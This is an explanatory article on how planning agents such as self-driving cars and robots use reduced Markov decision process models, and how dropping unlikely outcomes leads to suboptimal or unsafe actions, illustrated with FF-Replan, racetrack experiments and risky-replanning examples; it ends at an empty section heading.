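# Planning with simplified models: how limited computation leads to unsafe or suboptimal actions

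## Why do agents plan with simplified models?

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing actions by predicting their likely results. An agent (such as a warehouse robot, a game-playing program or a self-driving car) does this using a model that describes the situations the agent can be in, the actions it can take and what each action may lead to. A more detailed model usually predicts better but takes longer to solve. An agent with a deadline therefore often plans with a simpler model than the best one it has, and some of the resulting plans are wasteful or dangerous.

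A self-driving car approaching a bend at 20 metres per second has to choose its speed before it gets there, because tyres that are already sliding have little grip left for braking. A detailed model could include the wetness of the road, the load on each wheel and a van that may be standing just out of sight, but the detail doesn't help if the car reaches the bend before it has solved the model. A model that assumes a dry, empty road gives an answer almost at once, and on most days that answer is fine.

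### The problem in symbols

The usual mathematical model of such a choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). It specifies states, actions, the probabilities of each action's outcomes, and costs or rewards. Because a drive has a destination, it is a stochastic shortest path problem, an MDP where the aim is to reach a goal state at the lowest expected cost. *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) writes such a problem as $\langle S, A, T, C, s_0, S_G\rangle$. $S$ is a finite set of states and $A$ a finite set of actions. $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $C(s,a)$ is the cost of taking $a$ in $s$. The agent starts in $s_0$ and incurs no further cost once it reaches a state in the goal set $S_G$. "Markov" means that the present state includes everything from the past that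 helps predict the future, so if the car's speed matters, it has to be part of the state.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. $V^*(s)$ stands for the lowest expected cost of getting from $s$ to a goal, and $Q^*(s,a)$ for the expected cost of taking $a$ now and acting optimally from then on. The Bellman equation ties the two together:

$$V^*(s)=\min_{a\in A} Q^*(s,a),\qquad Q^*(s,a)=C(s,a)+\sum_{s'\in S}T(s,a,s')\,V^*(s')$$

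An action's total expected cost is its immediate cost plus the average future cost over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. The best action is the one with the lowest total.

Some invented numbers for the bend show the equation at work. Let cost be time in seconds, and let the road after the bend take another 60. If the car holds its speed, it clears the bend in 3 seconds but has a 1 in 100 chance of sliding off. If it brakes, it needs 5 seconds and the chance falls to 1 in 10,000. Sliding off costs 10,000 seconds of recovery before the trip is over. Then $Q^*(\text{hold}) = 3 + 0.99\times 60 + 0.01\times 10{,}000 = 162.4$, while $Q^*(\text{brake}) = 5 + 0.9999\times 60 + 0.0001\times 10{,}000 \approx 66.0$. The car should brake. (The recovery also has a technical job. The standard definition assumes that some policy reaches a goal with certainty from every state, and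 a wreck that never arrives anywhere would break that assumption.)

### Too many states

The equation defines $V^*$ in terms of itself, so algorithms approximate it iteratively. Value iteration, the simplest, starts with a guess for the value of every state, uses the right-hand side to compute new values, and repeats until the values barely change. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, each iteration takes on the order of $|A||S|^2$ steps, or fewer if each action leads to only a few states.

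Solving an MDP is tractable relative to the number of states. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 2013; first published in 1995) points out that linear programming solves any MDP in time polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions and the bits that encode the probabilities and costs. It adds that the algorithms with this guarantee are so slow that people rarely use them. *Randomized Linear Programming Solves the Discounted Markov Decision Problem* (2017) credits Ye with a later proof that policy iteration, another classic method, needs a number of rounds that does not depend on those bits, at least for MDPs that discount future costs by a fixed factor.

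But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables used to describe the road, because every combination of values is a separate state. Position along the lane, position across it, speed, heading, rate of turn and grip are six variables. The distance and speed of each of two other vehicles add four more. If each variable takes ten values, which is coarse (a speed range of 40 metres per second is divided into steps of 4), the model has $10^{10}$ states.

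If an action could lead from any of the $10^{10}$ states to any other, one round of value iteration for that action alone would involve $10^{20}$ pairs of states, and a computer that handled a billion pairs a second would need over 3,000 years. On real roads, each action can lead to only a few states. With five actions of four outcomes each, a round has $2\times10^{11}$ terms and takes the same computer 200 seconds. The car travels four kilometres in that time, and value iteration needs many rounds.

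A tenfold gain in computing speed lets an agent handle only roughly one more variable. A better algorithm is also unlikely to remove the problem in general. Littman (1997), in *Probabilistic Propositional Planning*, proved that deciding whether a successful plan exists is EXPTIME-complete when the problem is written in compact, variable-based form, so no algorithm can solve every such problem in time polynomial in the length of its description. This result applies to the worst case. Particular problems often have structure that makes them far easier, and most practical work in the field relies on that structure.

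An agent doesn't need a plan for states it cannot reach. A car 50 metres from a bend, for example, doesn't need a plan for being in the next town three seconds later. Heuristic search algorithms such as LAO* and LRTDP start from $s_0$ and use a quickly computed estimate of the remaining cost to explore only the states that promising actions can lead to. Their running time therefore depends heavily on the number of reachable states, as *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models* (Pineda and Zilberstein, 2019) stresses.

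That number depends on how many outcomes each action has. If each step has three possible outcomes, ten steps under a fixed policy can unfold in $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ ways, compared with one way if each step has a single outcome. Many of the 59,049 sequences pass through the same states, so the real saving in computation is smaller. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein tested a reduction known as determinization, in which the planner keeps only the most likely outcome of every action, on sixteen problems about car charging, racing and sailing. Planning time, including replanning along the way, was 31 to 99.9 percent lower than when solving the full problem.

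### The world does not wait

Slow planning matters more when the environment changes while the agent is computing. The textbook Markov decision process (MDP) assumes that nothing changes between the moment the agent observes a state and the moment it acts. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish et al., 2026) drops that assumption. Its environment advances one frame at fixed intervals and applies whatever action the agent has submitted by then, or a fallback (typically doing nothing) if there is none. The agents plan by simulating possible continuations of a game. In Pac-Man, Tetris and the board game Hex, running more simulations led to better actions but delayed them.

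An agent trained without time pressure can fail badly when it has to act in real time. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to play a version of Snake that paused while the model reasoned, then had it play without the pauses. When the game advanced after every 200 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, the agent's reward was 0.16, compared with 0.94 for an agent trained under time pressure with their full method. When the game advanced every 50 tokens, the rewards were 0.02 and 0.85. An agent can also reach a decision too late to use it. In Tetris, for example, a player may keep comparing placements until there is no time left to move the piece (*Realtime-Bench*, 2026).

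A vehicle with a slower planner travels further between decisions. *AlphaTruck* (Rana, Thorpe and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-fifth-scale truck that drives itself off road at 6 to 10 metres per second. Its controller uses a form of model predictive control, in which it optimises a short sequence of actions with a model, carries out the first and then optimises again. With a "bicycle model", which treats the vehicle as if it had one front and one rear wheel, this loop runs 50 times a second, so at 10 metres per second the truck travels 20 centimetres between decisions. With a learned model of about 600,000 parameters, the loop runs 30 times a second and the truck travels 33 centimetres. In both cases, the truck also moves while the pipeline computes each command, so the command is based on an out-of-date state. The learned model's better path tracking justified the slower loop mainly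 at high speed. Below about 4 metres per second, the bicycle model tracked the path equally well.

Planning time varies widely among planners for ordinary driving. *Safe and Stylized Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Driving via Diffusion Model* (2026) reports a delay of about 93 milliseconds on a real vehicle, during which a car moving at 20 metres per second travels less than two metres. In *MPCFormer* (2025), the optimising part of the planner takes 24.9 milliseconds with the shortest look-ahead and 95.0 with the longest, and the whole system still fits its interval of 0.2 seconds. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) measured about 4 seconds for a single trajectory from a large driving model that reasons in words first. In that time, the car in the example would travel 80 metres and pass the bend.

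Robot arms can work slowly, so researchers have tried planning their actions with models that generate video of the future. *World Action Planner* (2026) reports taking about 17 seconds to predict 20 frames. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) compares one such video model, Cosmos, with a model that predicts only a compressed summary of the next image. Cosmos took 4 minutes to choose one action, while the other model took 16 seconds, even though it examined ten times as many candidates per round. The faster model also did better on most tasks. For example, it picked up and placed a cup in 80 percent of trials, while Cosmos never succeeded. Each success rate is based on only ten trials, and *LaLa-World* (2026) objects that the models in such comparisons also differ in training data, predictor size and the form of the actions, so the comparisons can't show that leaving out visual detail caused the difference.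 They do show that planning one pick-and-place with a model that predicts every pixel may take over an hour.

The idea that a rational agent should account for the time and computation its own thinking uses is older than any of these systems. Horvitz (2013) argued in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, which dates from 1987, that when a complete analysis is out of reach, one should weigh the expected benefits and drawbacks of the available approximations. In 1988 Dean and Boddy worked on planning under time limits, using algorithms that can return an answer whenever they are stopped. In 1991 Russell and Wefald defined the value of a computation as the improvement it brings to the decision minus the loss from carrying it out. This definition is the root of what researchers now call metareasoning.

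### Five ways to simplify

With the bend as the example, a planner can make its model smaller or quicker in these ways:

- It can drop outcomes, for instance by planning as if the car never slid.
- It can merge states, so that a wet road and a dry one count as the same road.
- It can shorten the horizon, which is how far ahead it looks, and stop its predictions at the entrance to the bend.
- It can simplify the physics, for instance by assuming that the car always goes exactly where its front wheels point.
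- It can simplify other agents, as when it lets the oncoming van keep its lane and speed whatever the car does.

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein use the term "reduced model" strictly, for a model with fewer outcomes per action. In the wider sense, which Pineda and Zilberstein also use when they trace the history of the idea, a reduced model is any simpler version of the full model built to make planning faster. The full model is then the most detailed model the agent has, but it still doesn't describe the world perfectly.

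### Where a bad action comes from

Suppose the car takes the bend too fast. Its full model may have been wrong about the world. Or the full model was right and the reduced model departed from it, or the solver ran out of time before it had found the best action in whichever model it was using. Write $Q^w$ for the real expected cost of an action, $Q^*$ for its cost in the full model, $Q'$ for its cost in the reduced model and $\hat Q$ for the estimate the solver had when it stopped. Then

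$$|\hat Q - Q^w| \;\le\; |\hat Q - Q'| + |Q' - Q^*| + |Q^* - Q^w|$$

This section covers the middle term. In the invented example, a reduced model that keeps only the most likely outcome leaves out the slide, giving $Q'(\text{hold}) = 3 + 60 = 63$ and $Q'(\text{brake}) = 5 + 60 = 65$. The car therefore holds its speed, although that action's cost under its full model is 162.4. *Adaptive Modeling for Risk-Aware Decision Making* (Saisubramanian, 2019) warns that this kind of optimism can be catastrophic in extreme cases.

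The middle term is hard to treat on its own, though, because changing it usually changes the others. The argument for reduced models is that a simpler model leaves the solver more time, so a larger $|Q'-Q^*|$ may allow a smaller $|\hat Q-Q'|$, and the total can fall.

When the full model has errors, improving either the full model or the reduced one may not improve the plan. Rana and colleagues note that off road, the friction and deformation of the ground are hard to measure and vary from site to site, so even an elaborate simulation gets the braking wrong, and copying it more faithfully would only reproduce its mistakes. A better full model doesn't necessarily help either. Suppose the car learns that there is ice on the bend and raises the chance of a slide from 1 percent to 40. The reduced model still drops the slide because it is not the most likely outcome, so the plan stays the same.

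### Suboptimal and unsafe

An action is suboptimal if its expected cost is higher than that of the best action in the same state, that is, if $Q^*(s,a) > V^*(s)$. It is unsafe if it carries an unacceptable chance of serious harm. Driving round a dry bend at walking pace is suboptimal but safe. If every option is dangerous, even the optimal action is unsafe. In *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011) list maximising an objective and avoiding "disastrous" states with near certainty as different standards for judging an agent.

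A cost function captures the difference if it penalizes harm heavily enough. With the numbers above, braking has the lower expected cost as long as the penalty for sliding off the road is more than about 262 seconds. With a penalty of 100 seconds, holding speed becomes the optimal action, though the chance of leaving the road is still 1 in 100. In their charging experiments, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein attached a large penalty to any state from which the battery could no longer reach the required level before the owner left.

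A penalty for sliding off still lets the car trade safety for time. If the penalty is 10,000 seconds per slide, the car will accept an extra 1 percent chance of sliding off to save anything over 100 seconds. Someone who thinks that no time saving justifies a risk above 1 in 1,000 needs a constraint on the policy, which no single penalty will reproduce in every state. The penalty also works only on outcomes that are in the model. Once the planner has dropped the slide from its model, it scores holding speed at 63 seconds and braking at 65, whether the penalty is 10,000 seconds or ten million.

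## What goes wrong when a planner ignores unlikely outcomes?

A planner that drops outcomes from its model keeps a subset of each action's real outcomes and rescales their probabilities so that they sum to one again. Write $P_a$ for the set of outcomes that the planner keeps for action $a$, and $p_i$ for the probability of outcome $i$ in the full model. A kept outcome then has this probability in the reduced model:

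$$p'_i=\frac{p_i}{\sum_{j\in P_a}p_j}$$

Suppose an action has three outcomes with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the planner drops the third and rescales the other two to sum to 1, their probabilities rise to about 0.78 and 0.22. A determinization keeps only one outcome per action, which may not be the most likely one, and gives it probability 1.

Rounder numbers for the bend make the effect easy to follow. Taking the bend fast costs 1 and has a 0.1 chance of a slide, which costs another 100. Taking it slowly costs 3 and has a 0.01 chance of the same slide. In the full model,

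$$Q^*(\text{fast})=1+0.1\times100=11,\qquad Q^*(\text{slow})=3+0.01\times100=4,$$

so the car should slow down. A planner that keeps only the most likely outcome of each action drops both slides, which leaves costs of 1 and 3. It chooses to go fast and on average pays 7 more than it needs to, every time it meets such a bend.

The reduced model ranks the actions wrongly because dropping the slides takes 10 off the cost of going fast and only 1 off the cost of going slowly. If a slide had a 0.1 chance at either speed, the true costs would be 11 and 13, and the reduced model would still rank the actions correctly despite underestimating both costs. Slowing down helps only by making a slide less likely, so it has no benefit in a model without slides. The mistake also takes a while to notice from experience, since nine fast runs in ten go well and cost 1 instead of 3.

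### A competition winner that ignored probabilities

In 2004, FF-Replan, a planner that ignores unlikely outcomes, won the first International Probabilistic Planning Competition. Each entrant connected to a server that simulated the problem, and had 15 minutes to make up to 30 attempts at reaching the goal. Most entrants used MDP solvers. Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007) describe their method in *FF-Replan* and call it a strawman. The program keeps only the most likely outcome of each action and passes the resulting deterministic problem to FF, a fast planner for problems without uncertainty. It follows FF's plan until it reaches a state the plan didn't predict, then calls FF again from there.

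The competition's problems suited this method. Fourteen of the twenty involved stacking blocks or delivering boxes, where an action's intended outcome was also its most likely one, and a failure (a dropped block, a truck in the wrong city) took at most a few extra moves to fix. FF-Replan reached the goal in all 30 attempts on twelve of the fourteen. It never succeeded on the other two, both large block-stacking problems, apparently because FF took too long.

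FF-Replan did much worse on problems where a failure could be permanent. In one problem, a car can take either of two routes, only one of which has spare tyres. A flat tyre without a spare is a dead end, a state from which the goal can no longer be reached. FF-Replan reached the goal in 7 of 30 attempts, while another entrant reached it in all 30. The determinization leaves out flat tyres, so spares have no value in it and the planner does not favour the route that has them.

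Ignoring unlikely outcomes can hide a danger, as at the bend, but it can also remove the only way to the goal. This happened to FF-Replan in a travel problem where every journey ended with a "complete" action. The action had a very small chance of working, and the traveller had to repeat it until it did. The most likely outcome was that nothing happened. With only that outcome in the model, no journey could be completed, so FF found no plan and FF-Replan failed all 30 attempts.

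Yoon and colleagues attributed the victory to FF's speed and to competition problems that mostly did not test reasoning about probability. They suggested that organisers try a replanner on future problems to make sure it does not do well on them.

### Which problems expose the weakness?

In *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, Little and Thiebaux (2007) tried to identify the problems that require probabilistic planning, which they called "probabilistically interesting". A blog post, *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), summarises their conditions informally. There must be more than one path from the start to the goal, and where the paths divide, the agent's choice must affect which one it ends up on. There must also be a dead end that the agent can make more or less likely by its choice, at a point where either choice could still lead to the goal.

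The smallest example is a person stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. Calling for help is certain to work because people nearby can put the ladder back. Climbing down without it is quicker but carries a 40 percent chance of a fatal fall. Someone who considers only the most likely outcome of each action will climb down, because that is quicker and the most likely outcome, at 60 percent, is a safe descent.

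Little and Thiebaux tried two other ways of making the problem deterministic. Both turn every possible outcome into a separate action, so the person can choose between "climb and arrive" and "climb and fall". If the planner minimizes the number of actions, the plan is again to climb. If it instead minimizes the sum of the negative logarithms of the outcomes' probabilities, calling for help adds $-\ln 1=0$ and climbing adds $-\ln 0.6\approx0.51$, so the person calls for help.

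The logarithmic version solves this problem but, according to the blog post, fails on many others. One reason is that it scores each path separately, while an agent's chance of success may be spread over several. Suppose one action has two outcomes that both lead to the goal, each with probability 0.45, and another has a single such outcome with probability 0.6. The first action succeeds 90 percent of the time, but its best path scores $-\ln 0.45\approx0.80$, against 0.51 for the other. The planner minimizes this score, so it picks the action that succeeds 60 percent of the time.

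By these conditions the bend isn't an interesting problem, because it has no dead end. A car that slides off loses 100 but eventually gets home. Yet the determinizing planner's cost is 11, when it could have been 4. The condition about dead ends fits a contest that scores planners first by how often they reach the goal, as the 2004 competition did. When cost matters too, a planner can do badly even if it always reaches the goal.

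### Planning for a few exceptions

Pineda and Zilberstein define a family of reduced models that range from determinization to the full model. The planner treats at most $l$ of each action's outcomes as primary and the rest as exceptions. It plans for any number of primary outcomes, but for at most $k$ exceptions on any one run to the goal. FF-Replan's original model has $l=1$ and $k=0$.

To keep track of the exceptions, the planner adds a counter $j$ to the state. A state of the reduced model is a pair $\langle s,j\rangle$, where $s$ is an ordinary state and $j$ is the number of exceptions that the plan still allows for. The agent starts in $\langle s_0,k\rangle$. The costs and goals stay the same, and if outcome $i$ of action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, the new transition probabilities are

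$$T'(\langle s,j\rangle,a,\langle s',j'\rangle)=\begin{cases}p_i & \text{if } j>0,\ i\in P_a,\ j'=j\\ p_i & \text{if } j>0,\ i\notin P_a,\ j'=j-1\\ p'_i & \text{if } j=j'=0,\ i\in P_a\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

While the counter is above zero, the planner uses the true probabilities of all outcomes. Each exception lowers the counter by one, and primary outcomes leave it unchanged. Once the counter reaches zero, the planner considers only primary outcomes, with their probabilities rescaled.

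This model has $k+1$ copies of every state in the original, but far fewer of its states are reachable. If every action has one primary outcome and one exception, a ten-step plan can unfold in 1,024 ways in the full model. With $k=1$, it can unfold in only eleven ways, one with no exceptions and ten with a single exception.

Allowing one exception corrects the planner's choice at the bend. The car starts with $j=1$, so the planner includes the 0.1 probability that going fast leads to a slide, which reduces $j$ to zero. With the slide's cost of 100 weighted by its true probability, going fast has an expected cost of 11 and going slowly has an expected cost of 4, so the car slows down.

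Planning for a single exception can leave an agent unprepared for a second one that follows immediately. When the counter reaches zero, Pineda and Zilberstein's agent carries out one more action from its current plan while it computes a new plan with a full counter. As long as planning takes no longer than that action, the agent never has to pause. But the action comes from the part of the plan that contains no exceptions. Suppose a slide in the first bend throws the car straight at a second, identical bend. The car then takes the second bend fast, with a 1 in 10 chance of sliding again. This error occurs only just after a first slide, which is rare, so it hardly matters on average. The expected cost of both bends is 8.07, compared with 8 for the best policy and 22 for a car that takes both fast.

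### Results on the racetrack

Pineda and Zilberstein tested the family on a simulated race car. The state is the car's position on a grid and its speed in two directions. With each move the car can raise or lower each speed by one unit or leave it unchanged, which makes nine actions. Sometimes the car slips and its speed doesn't change, and sometimes the change is wrong in one direction. The aim is to reach the finish in as few moves as possible.

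For each of three tracks, they compared the best possible determinization with the best possible model that keeps two outcomes per action, both with $k=0$. They also tried the all-outcomes determinization, which turns each outcome into a separate action, as in the rooftop example. The table gives each plan's extra cost relative to the optimal policy.

| Track | States | Best determinization | Best two-outcome model | All-outcomes determinization |
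|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 239 | 9.22% | 5.40% | 126.8% |
| Medium | 2,219 | 28.18% | 7.42% | 118.6% |
| Large | 24,587 | 48.91% | 11.53% | 102.8% |

The first two columns of percentages are exact, because Pineda and Zilberstein show that an agent that plans with a given reduction and replans in this way follows a Markov chain, whose expected cost can be calculated directly. The figures for the all-outcomes determinization come from 1,000 simulated runs. "Best" means best in hindsight, because finding these models requires fully evaluating every candidate, which takes more computation than the planning that a reduction is supposed to save. A determinization chosen by a rule of thumb could at best match the first column of percentages. The penalty for determinization grows from track to track, but the tracks differ in shape as well as size, so three tracks aren't enough to show that size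 is the cause.

A later experiment in the same article varied $k$ on another track, with 34,897 states and three alternative finish lines. The chance of slipping was 0.1, and the chance of an error in one direction was 0.05. The planner treated only the most likely outcome of each action as primary.

| Exceptions allowed ($k$) | Extra cost over the optimal policy | Planning time relative to the full model |
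|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 to 35% | about 0.01% |
| 1 | 2.4 to 3.7% | 0.3 to 1.8% |
| 2 | 1.0 to 1.5% | 7 to 25% |
| 3 | 0.4 to 0.8% | 48 to 119% |

Allowing one exception gave most of the gain and took under 2 percent of the full model's planning time. With three exceptions allowed, one of the three problems took longer to solve than it did with the full model. Keeping a second primary outcome without allowing exceptions helped less. It reduced the number of moves for two finish lines but slightly increased it for the third, from 23.83 to 24.09, so a model that includes more of the possible outcomes can produce a worse plan.

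These costs exclude planning time. An earlier paper, *Planning Under Uncertainty Using Reduced Models* (Pineda and Zilberstein, 2014), added planning time to the cost of acting, counting each move as one second. Determinization needed 2 to 5 milliseconds of planning per run, while the full model needed 3.5 to 4.9 seconds with the same search algorithm. But with $k=0$ the car had no action ready after an exception, so it had to brake to a halt before it could replan. The total cost of determinization was at least 30 percent higher than that of an ideal agent that plans optimally in no time, and the total for the full model was at least 19 percent higher. With $k=1$ the excess was 4 percent or less.

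In the 2019 article, the planner also had a fixed time before each move, from 0.05 to 6.4 seconds. With up to 0.2 seconds, the model with one primary outcome and one exception did best. The full model needed at least 3.2 seconds per move to match it. With $k=0$, extra time made no difference because the planner had already solved its model completely, and the remaining error was in the model.

### Why not keep the worst outcome?

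If planning for only the most likely outcome is too optimistic, an obvious fix is to plan for the worst outcome instead. This works perfectly in Triangle Tireworld, a well-known test problem that Little and Thiebaux devised. A car drives between places on a triangular map and may get a flat tyre on any move. Only some places have a spare, and a car with a flat and no spare can't move again. The problem has two possible determinizations, one in which no move causes a flat and one in which every move does.

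Pineda and Zilberstein ran each model 50 times on each of ten maps of increasing size. With "no flat" as the primary outcome, the car reached the goal 30 times on the first map, 10 times on the second, 4 times on the third and never on the other seven. With "flat" as the primary outcome, it succeeded all 50 times on each of the first nine maps and 28 times on the tenth, where the planner ran out of time. Their 2014 version, with 100 runs per map, has the same pattern.

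(The 2019 article gives 60 percent in one place as the chance of a flat and in another as the chance of no flat. The problem file printed in the 2014 paper settles it: a flat has probability 0.4. The better determinization therefore keeps the *less* likely outcome.)

Assuming a flat at every move works here because the risk is the same on every road. The routes differ in whether the car can repair a flat, and a planner that expects a flat everywhere will drive only where there are spares. At the bend, however, the actions differ in how *likely* the bad outcome is. If the planner keeps only the slide, going fast has a cost of $1+100=101$ and going slowly has a cost of $3+100=103$. The pessimistic car therefore goes fast, just like the optimistic one, because it treats the slide as certain at any speed, so slowing down only adds to the cost.

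Pessimism can also leave the agent with no plan. Pineda and Zilberstein report that keeping only each action's worst outcome performs poorly on the racetrack problem. If the worst outcome of trying to accelerate is to slip and gain no speed, a planner that assumes this every time can't find a way to leave the starting line. In the travel problem from the 2004 competition, the worst outcome of each "complete" action is that nothing happens, which is also the outcome that made FF-Replan fail.

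### Choosing one's luck

The all-outcomes determinization avoids this kind of failure because it keeps every outcome. If any path to the goal has a probability above zero, a complete planner will find one. After the 2004 competition, Yoon and colleagues rebuilt FF-Replan to use this determinization, and the new version solved the travel problem in all 30 attempts. It did not officially enter the 2006 competition, but it had or tied for the best success rate in most of that competition's nine domains and did better overall than the official winner.

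The weakness of the all-outcomes model is that it lets the planner choose an action's outcome, which is actually decided by chance. Suppose a gate on a short cut opens on one try in 100, each try takes 1 minute, and the detour takes 10 minutes. Getting through the gate takes 100 minutes on average. But in the all-outcomes model, "try the gate and it opens" is an action that takes 1 minute and always works, so the planner sends the agent to the gate. A planner that kept only the most likely outcome would treat the gate as never opening and correctly choose the detour.

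The racetrack has a gate of this kind, because a car that chooses not to accelerate still has a small chance of changing speed in any one of four directions. An all-outcomes planner can therefore plan to coast the whole way, assuming that each helpful change in speed will happen when needed. As Pineda and Zilberstein point out, such a plan has some chance of reaching the finish, but the model leaves out how small that chance is. This is how the extra cost could exceed 100 percent on all three tracks. In Triangle Tireworld, the same planner's success rate fell quickly as the maps grew, because it could always pick the version of each move in which the tyre survived. At the bend, it would pick "go fast and don't slide" for a cost of 1.

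Yoon and colleagues proposed a milder form of optimism called hindsight optimisation. The planner samples a random future, in which the outcome of every action is fixed, and finds the best plan for that future. It repeats this for many random futures and combines the results. The planner can no longer choose which outcomes occur, but it still knows them when it plans for each future, which a real agent doesn't.

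The bend example shows how much that knowledge lowers the planner's cost estimate. Suppose the outcomes at the two speeds are independent. In 90 percent of futures going fast is safe, and the cost is 1. In 9.9 percent only going slowly is safe, and the cost is 3. In the remaining 0.1 percent the car slides at either speed, and the cost is 101. The average is $0.9\times1+0.099\times3+0.001\times101\approx1.30$, while the true cost of the best action is 4. If the speed must be chosen now, the planner can still rank the two speeds correctly by averaging the cost of each one separately over the sampled futures. If the bend lies further down the road, the planner will underestimate the cost of the route that leads to it.

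RFF, another descendant of FF-Replan, adds states to its plan until the chance of meeting an unplanned one falls below a threshold. This makes replanning rarer, but the threshold doesn't depend on how bad the unplanned states are. Pineda and Zilberstein tested RFF with a threshold of 0.2, which would let a plan ignore a 0.1 chance of a slide whether the penalty for sliding was 100 or a million.

### Choosing which outcomes to keep

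None of these rules works everywhere, and sometimes a rule gives no answer. In the version of Triangle Tireworld from the 2008 competition, a flat has a probability of exactly 0.5, so neither outcome is the most likely. Pineda and Zilberstein's copy of the original FF-Replan succeeded in every run, but only because of how it happened to break the tie. Pineda (2019), in *Efficient Probabilistic Reasoning Using Partial State-Space Exploration*, calls the choice of reduction crucial to performance and says planning researchers have neglected it.

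Adding outcomes one at a time until the plan is good enough can fail, because a single added outcome may not improve the plan by itself. Pineda and Zilberstein give an example with two actions that each cost 1 before their consequences. Action A leads to a further cost of 100 with probability 0.1 and of 10 with probability 0.9, so it costs 20 on average. Action B leads to a further cost of 95 or 5 with equal probability, so it costs 51 on average. If the planner's model includes only A's bad outcome and B's good one, A seems to cost 101 and B seems to cost 6, so the planner chooses B. Adding A's missing outcome corrects A's cost to 20, but B still looks cheaper at 6. The planner switches to A only once B's bad outcome is in the model too.

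Pineda and Zilberstein's greedy algorithm starts with the full model of a small problem and repeatedly removes the outcome whose removal raises the plan's real cost the least. It skips any removal that would leave some state with no route to the goal. The planner then uses the same reduction on larger problems of the same type. A simpler method for determinizations tries every one of them in simulation on the smallest problem and keeps the one with the highest success rate, using cost to break ties. Both methods assume that small and large problems share the relevant structure. Pineda and Zilberstein call this a strong assumption, and they support it with evidence from a handful of test domains.

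On four domains from the 2008 competition, the search took about two minutes at most, and the determinizations it found follow no common rule. In the one for Triangle Tireworld, every move causes a flat tire. In the one for the travel domain, every "complete" action succeeds, although one of them actually succeeds only 1 time in 25. The planner succeeded in every run with these two determinizations. In Exploding Blocksworld, a block can detonate and destroy whatever it stands on. In the determinization for that domain, a block always detonates when the agent puts it on the table (true probability 0.4) and never detonates when the agent puts it on another block (true probability 0.1).

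No determinization was good enough in Exploding Blocksworld. With the best one and no exceptions, the planner succeeded at least once on only 3 of the 10 problems. It completed 214 of 500 runs when it allowed for one exception and 252 when it allowed for three. FF-Replan completed 187 runs when planning with the most likely outcomes and 200 when planning with all outcomes.

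## What happens when the agent must replan in a dangerous place?

A planner can choose the right action with a reduced model and still leave the agent in trouble, because the plan doesn't cover outcomes that the model omits. If one of those outcomes occurs, the agent has no planned action for its new state and has to replan wherever it is.

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein give the example of a robot on a pavement beside a street. Each move has a 0.1 chance of sliding it into the street at high speed and a 0.02 chance at low speed. A planner that ignores slides has no reason to slow down. Even at low speed, the robot has an 18 percent chance of sliding at least once in ten moves ($1-0.98^{10}$), after which it must replan in traffic. Their other example is a car that misses its turn and replans in the middle of an intersection.

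Correcting the ranking of actions does not cure this. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Shenoy (2018), in *Planning Using a Portfolio of Reduced Models*, proposed adjusting each action's cost to account for the outcomes that the planner drops. Write $\theta'(s,a)$ for the set of outcomes that the reduced model keeps. The adjusted cost is

$$C'(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-\sum_{s'\in\theta'(s,a)}T'(s,a,s')\,V^*(s')$$

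With the exact adjustment, going fast costs 11 and going slowly costs 4 at the bend where a slide costs 100. These are the same costs as in the full model, so the car slows down. Computing the exact adjustment requires solving the full problem, so in practice it is estimated from small samples. The plan still doesn't include what to do if the slow car slides, which happens in one run in 100.

### Defining risky replanning

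A risky state is one in which stopping to replan is dangerous. A person decides which states these are, and $D(s')$ is true for each of them. For a reduced model $M'$, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein define the set of problem states as

$$\mathrm{NSE}(M')=\{s' \mid T(s,a,s')>0 \;\wedge\; D(s')=\text{true} \;\wedge\; s'\notin\theta'(s,a)\}$$

These are the risky states that an action can actually lead to but that the reduced model omits from that action's outcomes. The street is one of them if the planner has left the slide out of its model. A lawn on the other side of the pavement doesn't count, because a robot can safely stop there to replan.

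The definition describes the model, so it doesn't measure how often the agent will get into difficulty. The street belongs to the set even if the robot's route never goes near it. It also belongs if the planner leaves the slide out of one action's outcomes but keeps it in another's, in which case the plan may include an action for the street. In their experiments, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein therefore count how many times the agent enters a risky state without an action to execute.

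NSE stands for "negative side effect", a term from a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues on safety problems in AI. Replanning in a risky state counts as one because it is harmful and results from simplifying the model; an agent that plans with the full model never has to replan. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) uses the term more broadly, for undesired effects that the agent's model never contained. In its example, a robot pushes a box across a rug and dirties it because the designers forgot about the rug. The pavement robot's problem is easier to fix, since its full model includes the slide and the planner only has to put it back into the simplified one.

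The full model lacks $D$. The textbook MDP assumes that the world doesn't change while the agent plans, so in the robot's model the street may be just another place, one move away from the pavement. An engineer could add a "stand still" action with realistic traffic and let the planner compute how dangerous a pause is, but that would make the model larger. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein instead ask a person to supply features of the risky states.

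### Why the detail belongs before the danger

Using the full model in the risky states doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the planner keeps every outcome of the robot's actions in the street, but only the most likely outcome of its actions on the pavement. The search starts on the pavement, and no action in the reduced model leads from there into the street. The search therefore never uses the extra outcomes and computes no action for the street.

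The planner can address both failures by instead keeping every outcome of actions the robot takes on the pavement. The street then becomes reachable in the model, so the plan has to include an action for it, such as driving straight back to the kerb. The planner also accounts for the slide when it compares the two speeds, so the robot may slow down.

A penalty for replanning in the street would not have this effect while the model omits the slide. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein point out that such a penalty helps only an agent that compares all the possible reduced models, which takes too much computation.

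### The 0/1 reduced model

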